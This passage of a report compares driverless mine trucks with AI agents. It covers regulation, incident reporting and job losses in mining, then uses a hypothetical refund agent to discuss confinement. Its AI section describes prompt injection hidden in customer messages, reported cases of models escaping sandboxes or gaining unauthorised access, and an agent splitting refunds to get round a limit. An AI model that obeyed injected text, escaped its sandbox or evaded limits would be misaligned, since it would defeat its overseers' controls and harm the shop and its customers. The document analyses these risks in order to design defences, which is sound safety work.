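Manufacturers sell the same trucks in many countries, so international standards can influence their design more than one state's code can. In September 2014, the Western Australian working group held a workshop with the committee drafting ISO 17757 to keep the code and the standard consistent. ISO published the standard in 2017 and revised it in 2019, but the 2015 code still lists it as "under development".

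ISO 17757 adds design requirements, such as protection against accidental mode changes, that a mine could put in a purchase contract. An engineer can check a truck against these requirements before it leaves the factory.

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It also can't specify how a particular mine should lay out its roads or train its water-cart drivers, because that depends on the site.

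The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body whose members include mining companies and their suppliers, has published guidance to help with these decisions. Its 2019 guideline on introducing autonomous systems covers planning, managing change, preparing the workforce and dealing with regulators. A 2020 guideline explains how to apply functional safety to autonomous mining. The group's 2021 paper on system safety addresses the main weakness of relying on functional safety alone by covering people, procedures and equipment together.

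The group's members know the equipment well and have the advantage of not needing a minister's approval to revise a guideline. In June 2026, members of Western Australia's advisory committee complained about how long it takes to get official codes approved. But the group's members also buy and sell the trucks, and nobody enforces their advice. Industry guidelines are most useful for explaining how to meet a legal duty and are a poor substitute for one.

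### Rules in other places

Outside Western Australia, most regulators rely on general mining law. The table compares the main checks, using British Columbia as the example for Canada because provinces regulate most Canadian mining.

| Place | Before the trucks start | Incidents without injuries | What outsiders can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Australia | Notice and 45-day wait | Mines report collisions and some near misses | Reports on selected incidents |
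| New South Wales | General duties and guidance from 2020 | Mines report some collisions and near misses | Investigation reports and some counts |
| Queensland | The mine's own safety management system | Mines report those that could have caused serious harm | Selected incidents |
| Chile | Approval for major changes to the mining method | Unclear | Little about individual incidents |
| United States | No approval of the trucks themselves | Mostly not reportable | A searchable national database |
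| British Columbia | General mine permit | Mines report some, including slides | Weekly summaries |
| China | General licence for the mine | Unclear | Local investigations of deaths |

New South Wales's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* sets binding rules on moving vehicles at every mine. It also requires mines to notify the regulator about some high-risk activities. Safety Solutions' *New WHS Mines and Petroleum regulation comes into effect in NSW* mentions commissioning shaft winders and building petroleum wells among these activities, but not introducing driverless trucks. The state's detailed advice on autonomous machines is in its 2020 guidance, which mines don't have to follow.

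Regulators can respond to an incident without writing new rules. After the 2023 Goonyella collision, Queensland's inspectorate warned other mines about restarting trucks after an outage. A reporting system that counted only injuries or broken parts would have missed the collision. Mines could act on the warning immediately, although nothing public shows how many did.

Chile's mine-safety regulation gives the state agency Sernageomin the power to approve mining methods and major changes to them. BHP's 2022 trial of four trucks at Escondida had authorisation only until 2023. A time limit makes the company return with its results before it continues, whereas a Western Australian mine can keep running its trucks indefinitely after the 45 days, as long as it follows its notice.

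The US Mine Safety and Health Administration doesn't approve haul trucks before surface mines use them. In December 2023 it issued a rule requiring mines to write a safety program for their surface vehicles. The program must include looking for new technology that could make the vehicles safer. The rule treats automation mainly as one possible way to reduce risk and doesn't set out the steps for introducing it.

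American reporting rules depend mostly on whether someone was hurt. Mines must also report certain other events, such as some fires and explosions, but not an ordinary collision between two empty vehicles. Of the 432 driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar, only three injured anyone, so an American mine with the same record might have had to report fewer than 1% of them. This may be another reason Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no automated equipment in the American database. The database is large and easy to search, but it omits most of the events that would reveal a problem before someone was killed.

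China has the most driverless trucks but is the hardest country to assess, because the incident reports outsiders can find are usually about deaths. Its government promotes automation partly to take people out of dangerous jobs, which gives officials a reason to encourage new fleets as well as inspect them.

### How much incident data is public?

Western Australia once had the best public record of what went wrong around driverless trucks. Much of what outsiders know about permission lines, mode changes and over-trust comes from the 53 incident summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick examined. The collection stops in May 2021, but the number of driverless trucks worldwide has since grown several-fold.

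Even that collection covered only a small share of the state's incidents. Either mines didn't report many of their collisions or the regulator didn't publish most of the reports it received.

For each reportable incident, mines must still tell the WA Government what people were doing and which machines were involved. Every quarter, they also report the number of incidents, injuries and deaths, and the hours their employees worked.

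The quarterly reports don't have to include the hours that trucks worked, so a collision rate can't be calculated from them. Injury rates per employee can also mislead once a mine removes its drivers. If a mine cuts its workforce from 500 to 400 and the number of injuries stays the same, its injury rate per employee rises by 25%. Adding truck hours to the reports, split between manned and driverless trucks, would solve this with little extra work, since the control software already records when each truck is running.

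In June 2026, members of the Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee raised similar problems with the state's mining statistics. They said the figures they received were out of date, sometimes lacked explanations for large changes and didn't show emerging issues. The regulator is working on an interactive dashboard, but it would be useful for studying driverless trucks only if users could separate their data from data on manned trucks.

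British Columbia's weekly summaries are now more useful because readers can see a hazard such as slippery roads developing before anyone is hurt. They don't cover the large oil-sands fleets in neighbouring Alberta.

Companies have some good reasons to keep incident reports private. A detailed report can identify a worker or reveal how a supplier's software works, and people may report fewer mistakes if they expect them to appear in the news. But Western Australia's older summaries left out most identifying details and were still specific enough for other mines to learn how a switched-off pickup could set a truck moving.

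## What happened to the drivers and their jobs?

Driverless trucks eliminate most driving jobs at a mine and create far fewer new ones. Even so, mining companies seem to have dismissed few of their own drivers because of automation, at least until recently. They moved many to other work, didn't replace others who left, and relied on temporary workers whose jobs were easier to end. But in August 2026, BHP told staff at a Pilbara iron-ore mine that it would make some roles redundant as more driverless trucks arrived.

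People who disagree about the effect on jobs often count different things. A mine can lose all its truck drivers while its total workforce shrinks only a little. If the company is hiring at other mines, employment in the region may even rise. Even if the totals stay the same, the new jobs can go to different people in different places.

### How much driving work disappears

The Canadian oil-sands company Suncor was unusually direct about jobs when it announced a large driverless fleet in January 2018. Its chief operating officer, Mark Little, said the trucks would remove the need for about 500 people and create about 100 new positions, according to Global News' *Driverless Haul Trucks Alberta Oil Sands*.

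The figure of 500 is plausible. Suncor's *The future of Canadian mining is autonomous* lists almost 120 driverless trucks now at its Base Plant site, and International Mining's *Suncor on its record autonomous ultraclass truck fleet* (2025) reports that they move all the ore there. Running one truck around the clock takes about four drivers, so a manned fleet of that size would need about 480. But Little was describing a plan, and Suncor doesn't appear to have published what happened to the 500 positions.

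BHP was more optimistic about South Flank, a mine in the Pilbara. Decena reported that in January 2022 BHP said converting the mine's 41 trucks to driverless operation would create up to 60 roles, and that it anticipated no job losses. But 41 trucks need about 164 drivers, so South Flank would have roughly 100 fewer jobs in hauling. BHP could still avoid job losses if it found the drivers other work.

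By the same estimate, Australia's 1,024 driverless trucks in July 2025 could do the work of about 4,100 drivers. Far fewer people lost their jobs, because some of the trucks may still have drivers and some mines never had drivers to replace. A new driverless mine instead creates fewer jobs than it would have if its trucks needed drivers.

*Automation at mines will have significant impact on jobs, tax revenues* (2016), from the Canadian research institute IISD, predicted that high-wage countries would lose more jobs, and lose them sooner. The early fleets in Australia and Canada fit that prediction. But most driverless trucks are now in China, and no comparable job figures for Chinese mines seem to be public.

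### How a mine can lose its drivers without redundancies

Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had led to no redundancies. In *Global perspectives on mining automation* (2023), a presentation from two months before their report, Haight made the stronger claim that no one had "involuntarily lost their job due to automation".

The report's more cautious wording is better supported, because much of its evidence came from company staff. Pascoe also interviewed people who still worked at the mine, so the interviews didn't include drivers who had already left and could have explained why.

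Some of the loss happens through attrition, which means that people leave and the company doesn't replace them. If a mine has D drivers, stops hiring, and a share q of them leaves each year, the number remaining after t years is:

D(1 − q)^t

If 20% of 164 drivers left each year and were not replaced, 84 would remain after three years and 54 after five. The 20% is illustrative, but turnover among Pilbara drivers has been high. A mine that plans its conversion five years ahead could therefore lose two thirds of its drivers without dismissing anyone, though people who would have applied for the vacant jobs would miss out.

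Hiring temporary workers also hides some of the job losses. Ken Smith, who led the local union at Suncor, told the energy magazine E&P that 400 to 500 union members drove the trucks and that only 77 would remain, all of them temporary. He accused Suncor of starting to hire temporary workers two years earlier to avoid paying them severance when it cut jobs. The company said it would retrain drivers to operate other heavy equipment.

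Smith's national union, Unifor, condemned the cuts but said it had worked with Suncor to ensure no permanent, full-time employees lost their jobs, according to Global News' *Union outcry as automation eats up 400 oilsands jobs*. These accounts are compatible if temporary workers held most of the jobs that were cut.

Australian mines have a similar arrangement called labour hire, in which an agency employs workers and supplies them to the mine. In July 2020, BHP promised "no job losses" when it announced 34 driverless trucks for Daunia, a coal mine in Queensland. The Mining and Energy Union's *Beware job cuts in disguise as driverless trucks roll in* (2020) replied that labour-hire jobs were already disappearing. A mine can stop using agency drivers without making any of the company's own employees redundant.

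If a hypothetical mine automated 40 trucks and no longer needed its 160 drivers, but created 60 new jobs, it would have 100 fewer jobs overall.

| What happens to the drivers | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Their labour-hire contracts end | 40 |
| They leave by choice | 50 |
| They take one of the 60 new jobs | 40 |
| They fill vacancies at the company's other mines | 30 |
| The company makes them redundant | 0 |

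The company can truthfully report 60 new jobs, 70 redeployed drivers and no redundancies. But the site has 100 fewer jobs, and 40 people lost their work against their will. The 30 drivers who moved to other mines also took vacancies that outsiders could have filled.

Rising production can offset the jobs lost to automation. If a company needs 10% fewer workers per tonne but mines 12% more, its workforce grows by about 1%. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force* argues that this is roughly what happened in Australia, where mines usually redeployed trained staff and rising output kept the net effect on employment negligible. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but it is little help to a driver whose contract ended, and it depends on output continuing to grow.

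It is also hard to say how many people would work in mining without automation. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that automation could increase employment by keeping otherwise unprofitable mines open.

### The 2026 cuts in the Pilbara

Mining Area C, next to South Flank, seems to be the clearest public case in Australia of a company linking redundancies to driverless trucks. In late August 2026, BHP told staff there that it would cut some roles as it extended the trucks to the mine's eastern pits. Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* cites industry sources who put the number at up to about 10% of the 1,596 workers, or roughly 160. That estimate doesn't allow for people who find other jobs at BHP. The company said it would prioritise finding affected workers new roles, and that telling them early gave them time to decide and start training.

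In October, BHP announced about 300 job cuts at four Pilbara mines, including Mining Area C, affecting about 2% of its 16,000 workers in the region. MiningMX's *BHP to cut 300 iron ore jobs in Australia as costs mount* (2026) attributed the cuts to falling iron-ore prices and rising fuel and shipping costs, not automation.

World Socialist Web Site's *BHP to cut 300 Pilbara iron ore jobs* (2026) noted that it isn't clear whether the 300 include the jobs already at risk at Mining Area C, so adding the two figures could count some jobs twice. The evidence also doesn't show that automation is responsible for all 300 cuts. The causes are hard to separate because a company trying to cut costs has more reason to remove the roles that driverless trucks make unnecessary.

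National employment figures don't settle the question either. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that the Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian skills body, projects that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10% by 2028. This is a forecast, and it also covers welders and flame cutters. A study that followed individual drivers from before a conversion until a few years after it would provide better evidence, but no one appears to have published one.

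### What unions have asked for

Unions have mostly tried to control how companies introduce the trucks rather than keep them out. In Queensland, the Mining and Energy Union wanted existing employees to have first claim on any new jobs. After the October announcement in the Pilbara, the Western Mine Workers Alliance said it would look for ways to reduce forced redundancies. Adam Woodage of the Electrical Trades Union went further and demanded proof that every redundancy was "genuinely required".

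Mining Magazine describes the unions' response in Australia as relatively benign. The unions have accepted more automation than their public statements might suggest, but they dispute the companies' account of its effects. The World Socialist Web Site argues that the unions help BHP make job cuts by negotiating over the details.

Companies and unions also clash over when workers are consulted. Suncor said it was working with the union to limit the effect on employees, but Smith said the local learned of the final job cuts from the press release. A union that finds out that late can still bargain over severance pay and retraining, but it has little chance to influence how many jobs are cut.

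### From 200 interviews to 80 transfers

To choose people for its driverless operation, one Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees and assessed their trust in autonomous systems, willingness to retrain and interest in the technology, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. It gave more weight to commitment and enthusiasm than to age. The mine transferred 80 people, who then began extensive training.

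At least 120 people were therefore not among those transferred, and the report doesn't mention what happened to them. Some may have kept driving elsewhere in the mine or moved to graders and water carts. Others may have taken severance pay or resigned. The report calls them only "employees", so they may not all have driven trucks.

The 80 are also a poor guide to how drivers in general cope with automation, because the mine chose people who already liked the technology and wanted to retrain. Their success wouldn't show that the others could have done the same. To judge the transition, outsiders would need to know how many of the 200 still worked for the company a year later, in which jobs and at what pay.

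BHP's count of more than 4,800 workers trained at Escondida, reported by Cambero and colleagues, is even harder to interpret. It indicates how many people the change affected, but not how many drivers found new work. The 33 driverless trucks there would otherwise have needed only about 130 drivers, so most of the 4,800 must have had other jobs. Many probably learned how to work safely near the trucks. People at an Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that giving all staff this kind of training was the mine's greatest challenge.

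### The new jobs

Driverless fleets need controllers, digital map editors, and technicians who look after sensors, software and radio networks. The Chilean mine set up a new maintenance-training programme and needed people with programming and cybersecurity skills. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that future miners would need more education, and some of the people they met were thrilled to be "so much more than just miners". Others worried about sitting all day, and controllers often work under heavy strain.

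Many people who used to drive trucks or run drills at Boddington, Newmont's gold mine in Western Australia, now oversee the machines from a control room. But according to Evans, Newmont acknowledged that others had chosen to leave rather than retrain. A count of redundancies would not include them, although they might have stayed if their old jobs had still existed.

BHP has spent about A$300 million on its FutureFit Academy, which has two training centres and offers paid courses leading to nationally recognised qualifications. The academy opened in 2020, takes people with no mining experience and retrains existing staff. Its apprenticeships include heavy diesel mechanics, mechanical fitting and boilermaking. These trades are useful because driverless trucks still need mechanics, but a driver would need a long apprenticeship to qualify. Rauso reported that BHP cut up to two dozen trainers,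 supervisors and office staff at its Perth centre in 2026, shortly before it announced the redundancies at Mining Area C.

Even excellent retraining can't create enough jobs for every driver. MINE quotes a 2021 paper predicting that new skilled jobs will never match the number lost to automation. Suncor planned to add one position for every five it removed, which fits that prediction.

No published figures appear to compare drivers' pay before and after they change jobs. The median Australian miner earns A$2,832 a week, or about A$147,000 a year. According to MINE, such high pay partly compensates for 12-hour shifts and life in remote camps. A driver who becomes a controller in a city might lose some of that pay, or might earn more because controllers are scarce.

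### Who gets the work, and where

Moving jobs from pits to city control rooms could help women enter mining, because the work there takes less physical strength and doesn't require weeks away from home. The World Bank's *Industry 4.0 in Developing Countries*, a brief on women in Chilean mining, calls this argument sound in theory but reports little empirical evidence for it. But if many of a mine's female employees drive trucks, automation could eliminate their jobs before it creates new ones, and the new technical jobs may go to people from trades with few women.

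Indigenous workers may be at greater risk of losing their jobs. Holcombe and Kemp (2018), in *Indigenous Employment Futures in an Automated Mining Industry*, expected the largest losses in countries where Indigenous employment had grown most, such as Australia and Canada. Their later article, *Indigenous peoples and mine automation*, explains that automation targets routine jobs and that Indigenous employees disproportionately hold manual and semi-skilled ones.

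Agreements between mining companies and Indigenous communities helped produce the earlier growth in Indigenous employment, but they may not prevent a decline. If a company promises 10% of its jobs to local Indigenous people and cuts its workforce from 1,000 to 800, it can keep the promise while employing 20 fewer Indigenous people. Control room jobs in a distant city may also be of little use to people who want to live on their traditional land. These are good reasons to expect harm, but Holcombe and Kemp were forecasting, and there seem to be no public figures on how many Indigenous drivers have lost work.

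Mining towns also risk losing jobs. Rio Tinto's control centre is near Perth airport, more than 1,500 km from its Pilbara mines. Anthony Middleton, president of the Shire of East Pilbara, told MQ World that automation would affect small towns "immensely". A union official added that governments had spent billions making these towns habitable and that the jobs were now moving away. *Automation and robotics in mining* (Paredes and Fleming-Muñoz, 2021) notes that supporters of new mines usually cite jobs as a leading local benefit, and driverless trucks weaken that case.

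But many Pilbara miners never lived in the towns. They fly in for a stretch of shifts and then fly home. MINE estimates that the region had 13,384 of these workers in 2023, five times as many as in 2011. Storey (2025) cites national estimates of 44,610 long-distance commuters in mining in 2011 and more than 100,000 in mining, oil and gas by 2023. The later figure includes oil and gas, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but long-distance commuting was already common before most of the driverless trucks arrived.

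The effect on a town depends on where the drivers whose jobs move have been living. If a driver who lives in Newman takes a control-room job in Perth, the town loses a household that used its shops and schools, but it loses much less if the driver already lived in Perth and flew in. *The Social Dimensions of Autonomous and Remote Operations* (2013), a three-year Australian study, modelled the economic effects on two Pilbara towns. Researchers could now compare such forecasts with what happened to the towns' populations and businesses, but no one seems to have published that comparison.

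### Losing the skill of driving

Automation can also erode skills that a mine still needs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that workers at an underground mine with automated drills had lost some of their manual drilling skill. The drills couldn't handle all types of ground, so workers who were getting less practice still had to take over in the most difficult conditions.

For haul trucks, the problem arises mainly when someone has to recover a stopped truck or move one for maintenance. The worker whose parked truck rolled into a light vehicle in February 2018 may have been out of practice. Mines that converted early can still call on people who spent years driving, but they will eventually retire. A mine that has always been driverless must hire experienced drivers from elsewhere or train people who have never hauled a load.

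Mixed fleets make it easier to keep these skills. At the Kiirunavaara iron-ore mine in Sweden, people who drive manual loaders can also learn to supervise semi-autonomous ones. Northparkes has only semi-autonomous loaders, so it will eventually have to train operators who have never driven a loader by hand.

Sharon Parker, an Australian researcher who studies technology and work, compares drivers losing their skills to pilots who forget how to fly because of too much automation. Airlines now use simulators and require pilots to fly manually for a minimum amount of time. A mine could do the same for the few people allowed to recover trucks, with regular simulator sessions and some real driving in a closed area. This would put people back in the cab for a few hours, but they would practise on an empty road instead of relearning to drive on a ramp with other trucks passing.

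## Can an AI agent be confined as a haul truck is?

Mines can confine driverless trucks because they control the land, the roads and the other traffic. A company can confine an AI agent about as tightly if it controls every system the agent can reach and everything the agent reads. That is possible in a test system but much harder once the agent deals with the public, because outsiders then write some of what it reads and the company can't always undo the agent's actions.

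A hypothetical online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the refund policy, and either requests a refund or passes the case to an employee. The shop first runs the agent in a test system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. Then it lets the agent handle real requests from 50 customers who have agreed to take part.

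### What a pit would be for software

For the refund agent, the pit is a set of permissions and limits rather than a place.

| Limit | Haul truck | Refund agent in the test system | Refund agent with 50 customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems it can reach | Roads that staff have mapped and released | Copies of the order records and refund service | The live order records and refund service |
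| Actions it may take | Drive, stop, tip a load | Read an order, request a refund, pass on a case | The same, but real money moves |
| Data it may read | The map, its sensors, other vehicles' positions | Invented orders and messages | The 50 customers' orders and messages |
| Spending and time | Speed limits | Limits on computing costs and time per case | The same, plus limits on refunds |
| People it can affect | Anyone in the autonomous area | The testers | The customers, and staff who take over cases |

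Engineers have already extended operational design domains beyond vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a definition that covers any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general AI model without such a domain, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, the shop should assess the refund agent rather than the model it runs on, and assess again if it wants the same model to set prices.

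Khlaaf's version of the domain covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, assets such as data and money, and protected characteristics such as race and disability. The last of these has no real equivalent in a haul truck's domain. But a refund agent could stay within every spending limit and still refuse more claims from people who write in a second language, so the shop would have to test for this bias.

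For software that helps run a company, much of the operating environment consists of rules. In *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Romanova (2024) suggests writing company policies in two versions, one for people and one for AI systems. The shop's staff may know what "within a reasonable time" means, but the agent's version needs a number, such as 30 days after delivery.

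Romanova also points out that trains, despite their speed and power, are several times safer than cars because they run on their own tracks instead of sharing public roads. Regulators have similarly set separate disclosure, testing and monitoring requirements for high-speed trading software. For the refund agent, the test system is like a separate track, and a customer inbox is closer to a public road.

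### The refund agent's domain

Shakeri writes each condition of a domain as an attribute, a relation and a value, so each condition is either true or false at any moment. "Refund ≤ $50" has this form, but "be generous with loyal customers" doesn't. The table gives the conditions for the stage with 50 customers. The runtime is the program that runs the agent and carries out its commands.

| Condition | Check that enforces it | Response when the check fails |
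| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent connects only to the order records and refund service | Network rules, and an account with no other access | Block the connection and suspend the agent |
| It uses only three commands: read an order, request a refund, pass on a case | The runtime rejects all others | Log the attempt, and suspend the agent after three |
| It reads only the current customer's records | A database filter that the agent can't change | Return nothing and log the request |
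| The customer is one of the 50 | The refund service checks a list | Pass the case to an employee |
| The refund is at most $50, and no more than the price paid | The refund service compares the amounts | Pass the case to an employee |
| The money goes back to the card that paid | The refund service accepts no other destination | Reject the request and alert an employee |
| Refunds total at most $500 a day | The refund service sets money aside before paying | Hold new refunds until the next day |
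| The order has had no earlier refund | The refund service looks up the order number | Return the earlier result without paying again |
| The case takes at most 20 steps and 10 minutes | The runtime counts both | Pass on the case with a record of what happened |
| The model and its instructions are the versions the shop tested | The runtime compares version numbers | Don't start the agent |
| The customer's claim is true | No exact check; an employee looks at photos | Hold the refund |

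None of these checks relies on the model to enforce its own limits. If the shop only wrote "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, the model could misread or disregard them. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), states, "No security property this system needs can be enforced by a prompt." Jin and Jiao (2026) built a runtime, described in *Agentao*, in which the model only proposes actions and the host program authorises them.

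The limits on each refund, the daily total and the number of steps can't replace one another. A limit of $50 per refund would, alone, still allow 1,000 refunds of $50. *Agentic Security* recommends the same combination for penetration testing, with separate limits on each tool call, the whole session and the number of turns.

The refund service sets money aside because checking the balance isn't enough. Suppose $60 of the day's limit is left and two copies of the agent each request a $50 refund at the same moment. If the service only checks the balance, both requests can pass, and the shop goes $40 over its limit. If it sets aside $50 for one request, only $10 is left and the other has to wait. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that reserves computing resources this way, and Hitachi's system reserves road sections the same way.

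Like a truck, an agent needs room to stop. *Agentic Security* recommends reserving 5% to 10% of a session's budget for the final report. The refund agent could reserve its last two steps to write a note to the employee who takes over.

The responses in the table differ because the failures are different. A request for a $70 refund is ordinary, so the agent can pass it on and start the next case. An attempt to connect to an unknown system may mean that nobody understands what the agent is doing, so it should stay off until someone deliberately releases it, like a truck in suspended mode. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, adds stopping conditions unrelated to limits, such as missing evidence or observations that keep contradicting each other. The agent should also stop if the shop's records show that a parcel arrived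 but the courier's show that it was lost.

### Conditions that interact

A case can pass each check and still look wrong as a whole. A $49 refund, a new account and a claim made an hour after delivery are each normal, but together they might suggest fraud. Christensen and colleagues point out that engineers can often set the range for each condition but find the connections between conditions almost impossible to define in advance.

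They propose building the domain from recorded cases instead. Each recorded case i gives a new case x a similarity score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1. The method combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

The new case is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If a refund request scores 0.5 against one past case, 0.4 against another and zero against the rest, α(x) is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent could handle it. If the request scored only 0.1 against each of those two cases, α(x) would be 0.19 and the request would go to an employee.

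Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation problem, where conditions are measurements such as altitude. The method could work for amounts and dates in refund requests. It would do little against a careful fraudster, whose request looks just like the honest ones. Weak similarities can also accumulate, since a dozen scores of 0.1 combine to 0.72, so the shop would have to choose the threshold carefully.

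### Other ways to finish the task

A driverless truck can cross its boundary if it slides on a wet road or its map is wrong, but it doesn't look for another way to reach the crusher. An AI agent works out its own steps, which is much of why people use one. If the refund service rejects a $70 refund, the agent might request two refunds of $35. Each is under the $50 limit, so only the check for earlier refunds would catch the second.

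Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to keep them away from other systems. In tests reported in November 2026, frontier models sometimes used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

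The boundary can also be open without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from a test environment. The environment was supposed to be offline but had an internet connection by mistake. Similarly, a wrongly drawn geofence let a driverless drill into another crew's area in 2018.

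A pit's boundary combines earth banks and gates with software and rules. For an agent, the closest equivalent to an earth bank is the lack of a connection. If the test system has no link to the live payment service and holds no passwords for it, the agent can't pay a real customer, whatever it tries. The shop can't use this protection in the second stage, because the agent needs the live service to do its job.

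### Messages that contain instructions

Text that an AI agent reads can give it a new goal, whereas a rock on a haul road can make a truck stop but can't change its destination. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent treats them as if they came from its user. For example, a message about a broken lamp might include an instruction to approve the refund without asking for a photo.

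Models differ widely in how often this works against them. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises tests of several of Anthropic's models in 19 scenarios, run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. Even at the lower rate, a shop that opened its agent to everyone could expect about ten of every 10,000 hostile messages to succeed.

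*Agentic Security* describes a defence that limits the damage. The part of the system that reads untrusted text gets no tools and no network access, and its output reaches the rest of the system only as data. In the shop, one model could read the message and fill in a form with the order number, the amount, and a reason from a fixed list. A separate program would then decide what to do with the form.

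A hostile message could still make the first model enter a false reason for the refund. But the refund can't exceed $50 or go to a stranger's card, so the fraudster gains about as much as they would by lying to a human employee.

The test stage reveals little about this danger unless the testers write hostile messages themselves, because the refund agent's invented customers are otherwise honest. In a mine, by contrast, the first trucks meet the same kinds of rock and dust as the later ones.

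### Speed and unfinished work

An error in a mine's central software can also affect every truck, but each truck has to drive somewhere before it can hit anything. The refund agent can act immediately. If someone entered the refund period as 300 days instead of 30, and several copies of the agent together handled 100 refunds a minute, the shop could pay 1,000 wrong refunds in ten minutes, worth up to $50,000. The $500 daily limit would stop the payments after ten refunds of the maximum $50.

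A limit on money doesn't prevent harm that isn't financial. The shop may recover a mistaken payment, but it can't recall an email that contained another customer's address. That is a good reason to leave email out of the agent's commands and have the refund service send a standard reply.

Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping a truck. Suppose the refund service pays a customer, but its reply to the agent is lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may be paid twice. If the runtime stops the agent instead, the case looks unpaid, and an employee may pay it again by hand. If one reply in 200 were lost and every retry paid again, 10,000 refunds would include about 50 double payments.

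*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers deliberately cause faults such as lost replies, then record each retry, each resumed task and each effect on outside systems. They also prevent the test software from removing duplicates if the interface under test can't do so itself, since this would hide the weakness they want to find.

The shop checks for earlier refunds, which makes a repeated request harmless. It also needs a rule for cases where nobody knows whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* counts the whole reserved amount as used when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. This protects the limit, but a later accounting error can't undo a payment that has already happened.

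Restarting can be risky too, as it was for the truck at Goonyella. If the refund service fails for an hour, dozens of waiting requests may go through as soon as it restarts, including some that employees settled by hand during the outage.

### A new model inside the same limits

Replacing an agent's model is a bigger change than most software updates that mines test on their trucks. Engineers can compare the old and new versions of a fixed braking rule. But a model's design, as Khlaaf puts it, determines how it learns and not what it learns, so the shop can't use such a comparison to predict how a new model will judge a vague complaint.

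The old model might ask for a photo of every damaged item, and the new one might accept a convincing description instead. Both would stay under $50 and use only the permitted commands, so none of the exact checks would detect the difference. The shop might notice only weeks later that it was paying more refunds.

Changing the model can also make an agent safer, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% between two versions of Mythos suggests. Either way, results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The version check in the table keeps an untested model from starting, but only if the supplier changes the version number whenever it changes the model.

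### Where software has the advantage

Some software limits can be enforced more precisely than any limit in a mine. The refund service receives the exact amount of every request, so it can enforce a $50 limit by rejecting $50.01 every time, while a mine's engineers can only estimate how much grip a truck will have on a wet ramp.

Software can also record everything that happens at its boundary. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a test of agents that study electricity networks, logs every tool call with its inputs and result. It counts attempts to use unknown tools or exceed a budget, as well as the small formatting errors that it corrects automatically. Mine managers often learn of a near miss only if a driver reports it, whereas the shop would have a record of every rejected refund without anyone having to report it.

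An AI agent is also much easier to test. A mine can't brake a loaded truck on a wet ramp 100,000 times, but the shop could run 100,000 invented refund requests through its test system. If none of them caused a wrong payment, the shop could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrong payments is below 3 in 100,000.

That figure applies only to real requests that resemble the invented ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation, so tests have to cover the essential ones. The same is true of customers' messages, and fraudsters also change their methods when the old ones stop working.

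Exact checks also cover only what a computer can measure. The refund service can enforce a $50 limit perfectly and still refund a lamp that was never broken. Jin and Jiao say that their runtime checks permissions before every action but offers no formal safety guarantee.

### Which tasks resemble a closed pit

An agent's task is most like work in a closed pit when the company controls what the agent reads and keeps its mistakes from affecting anything outside until someone has checked the results. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes one such agent, which tries to improve predictions of how proteins fit together. It works in a private workspace, where the runtime checks the form of every action before carrying it out. When its exploration budget runs out, it can't run more analyses or submit new results.

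| Task | Resemblance to a closed pit | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving protein predictions in a private workspace | Strong | Mistakes stay in the workspace |
| Studying a simulated electricity network | Strong | No real equipment responds to the agent |
| Refunds in the test system | Strong, if it has no link to live payments | The shop writes every message |
| Refunds for 50 customers | Partial | The money limits are exact, but outsiders write the messages |
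| Changing settings on a live computer network | Weak | One command can cut off many people at once |
| Answering anyone who emails the company | Weak | Outsiders write the messages, and replies can't be recalled |
| Buying goods on the open web | Very weak | Other people control the sites and the text on them |

Limiting the refund agent to 50 customers instead of 5,000 reduces the harm it can do, but those 50 people can still write whatever they like to it.

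The shop could make the task more like driving in a closed pit by letting the agent only draft refunds and having an employee approve each one before any money is sent. But if the agent drafted 60 refunds an hour, the employee would have one minute for each, and might stop reading them closely after a few hundred correct ones.

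## Which mining practices carry over to AI agents?

Most of the mining practices carry over to AI agents, usually with changes. A fixed limit on machines per supervisor doesn't carry over, because nobody can follow an agent's steps as fast as it takes them. Training everyone affected works only for a company's own staff, since an agent's mistakes can also affect people outside the company.

| Mining practice | Does it carry over? |
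| --- | --- |
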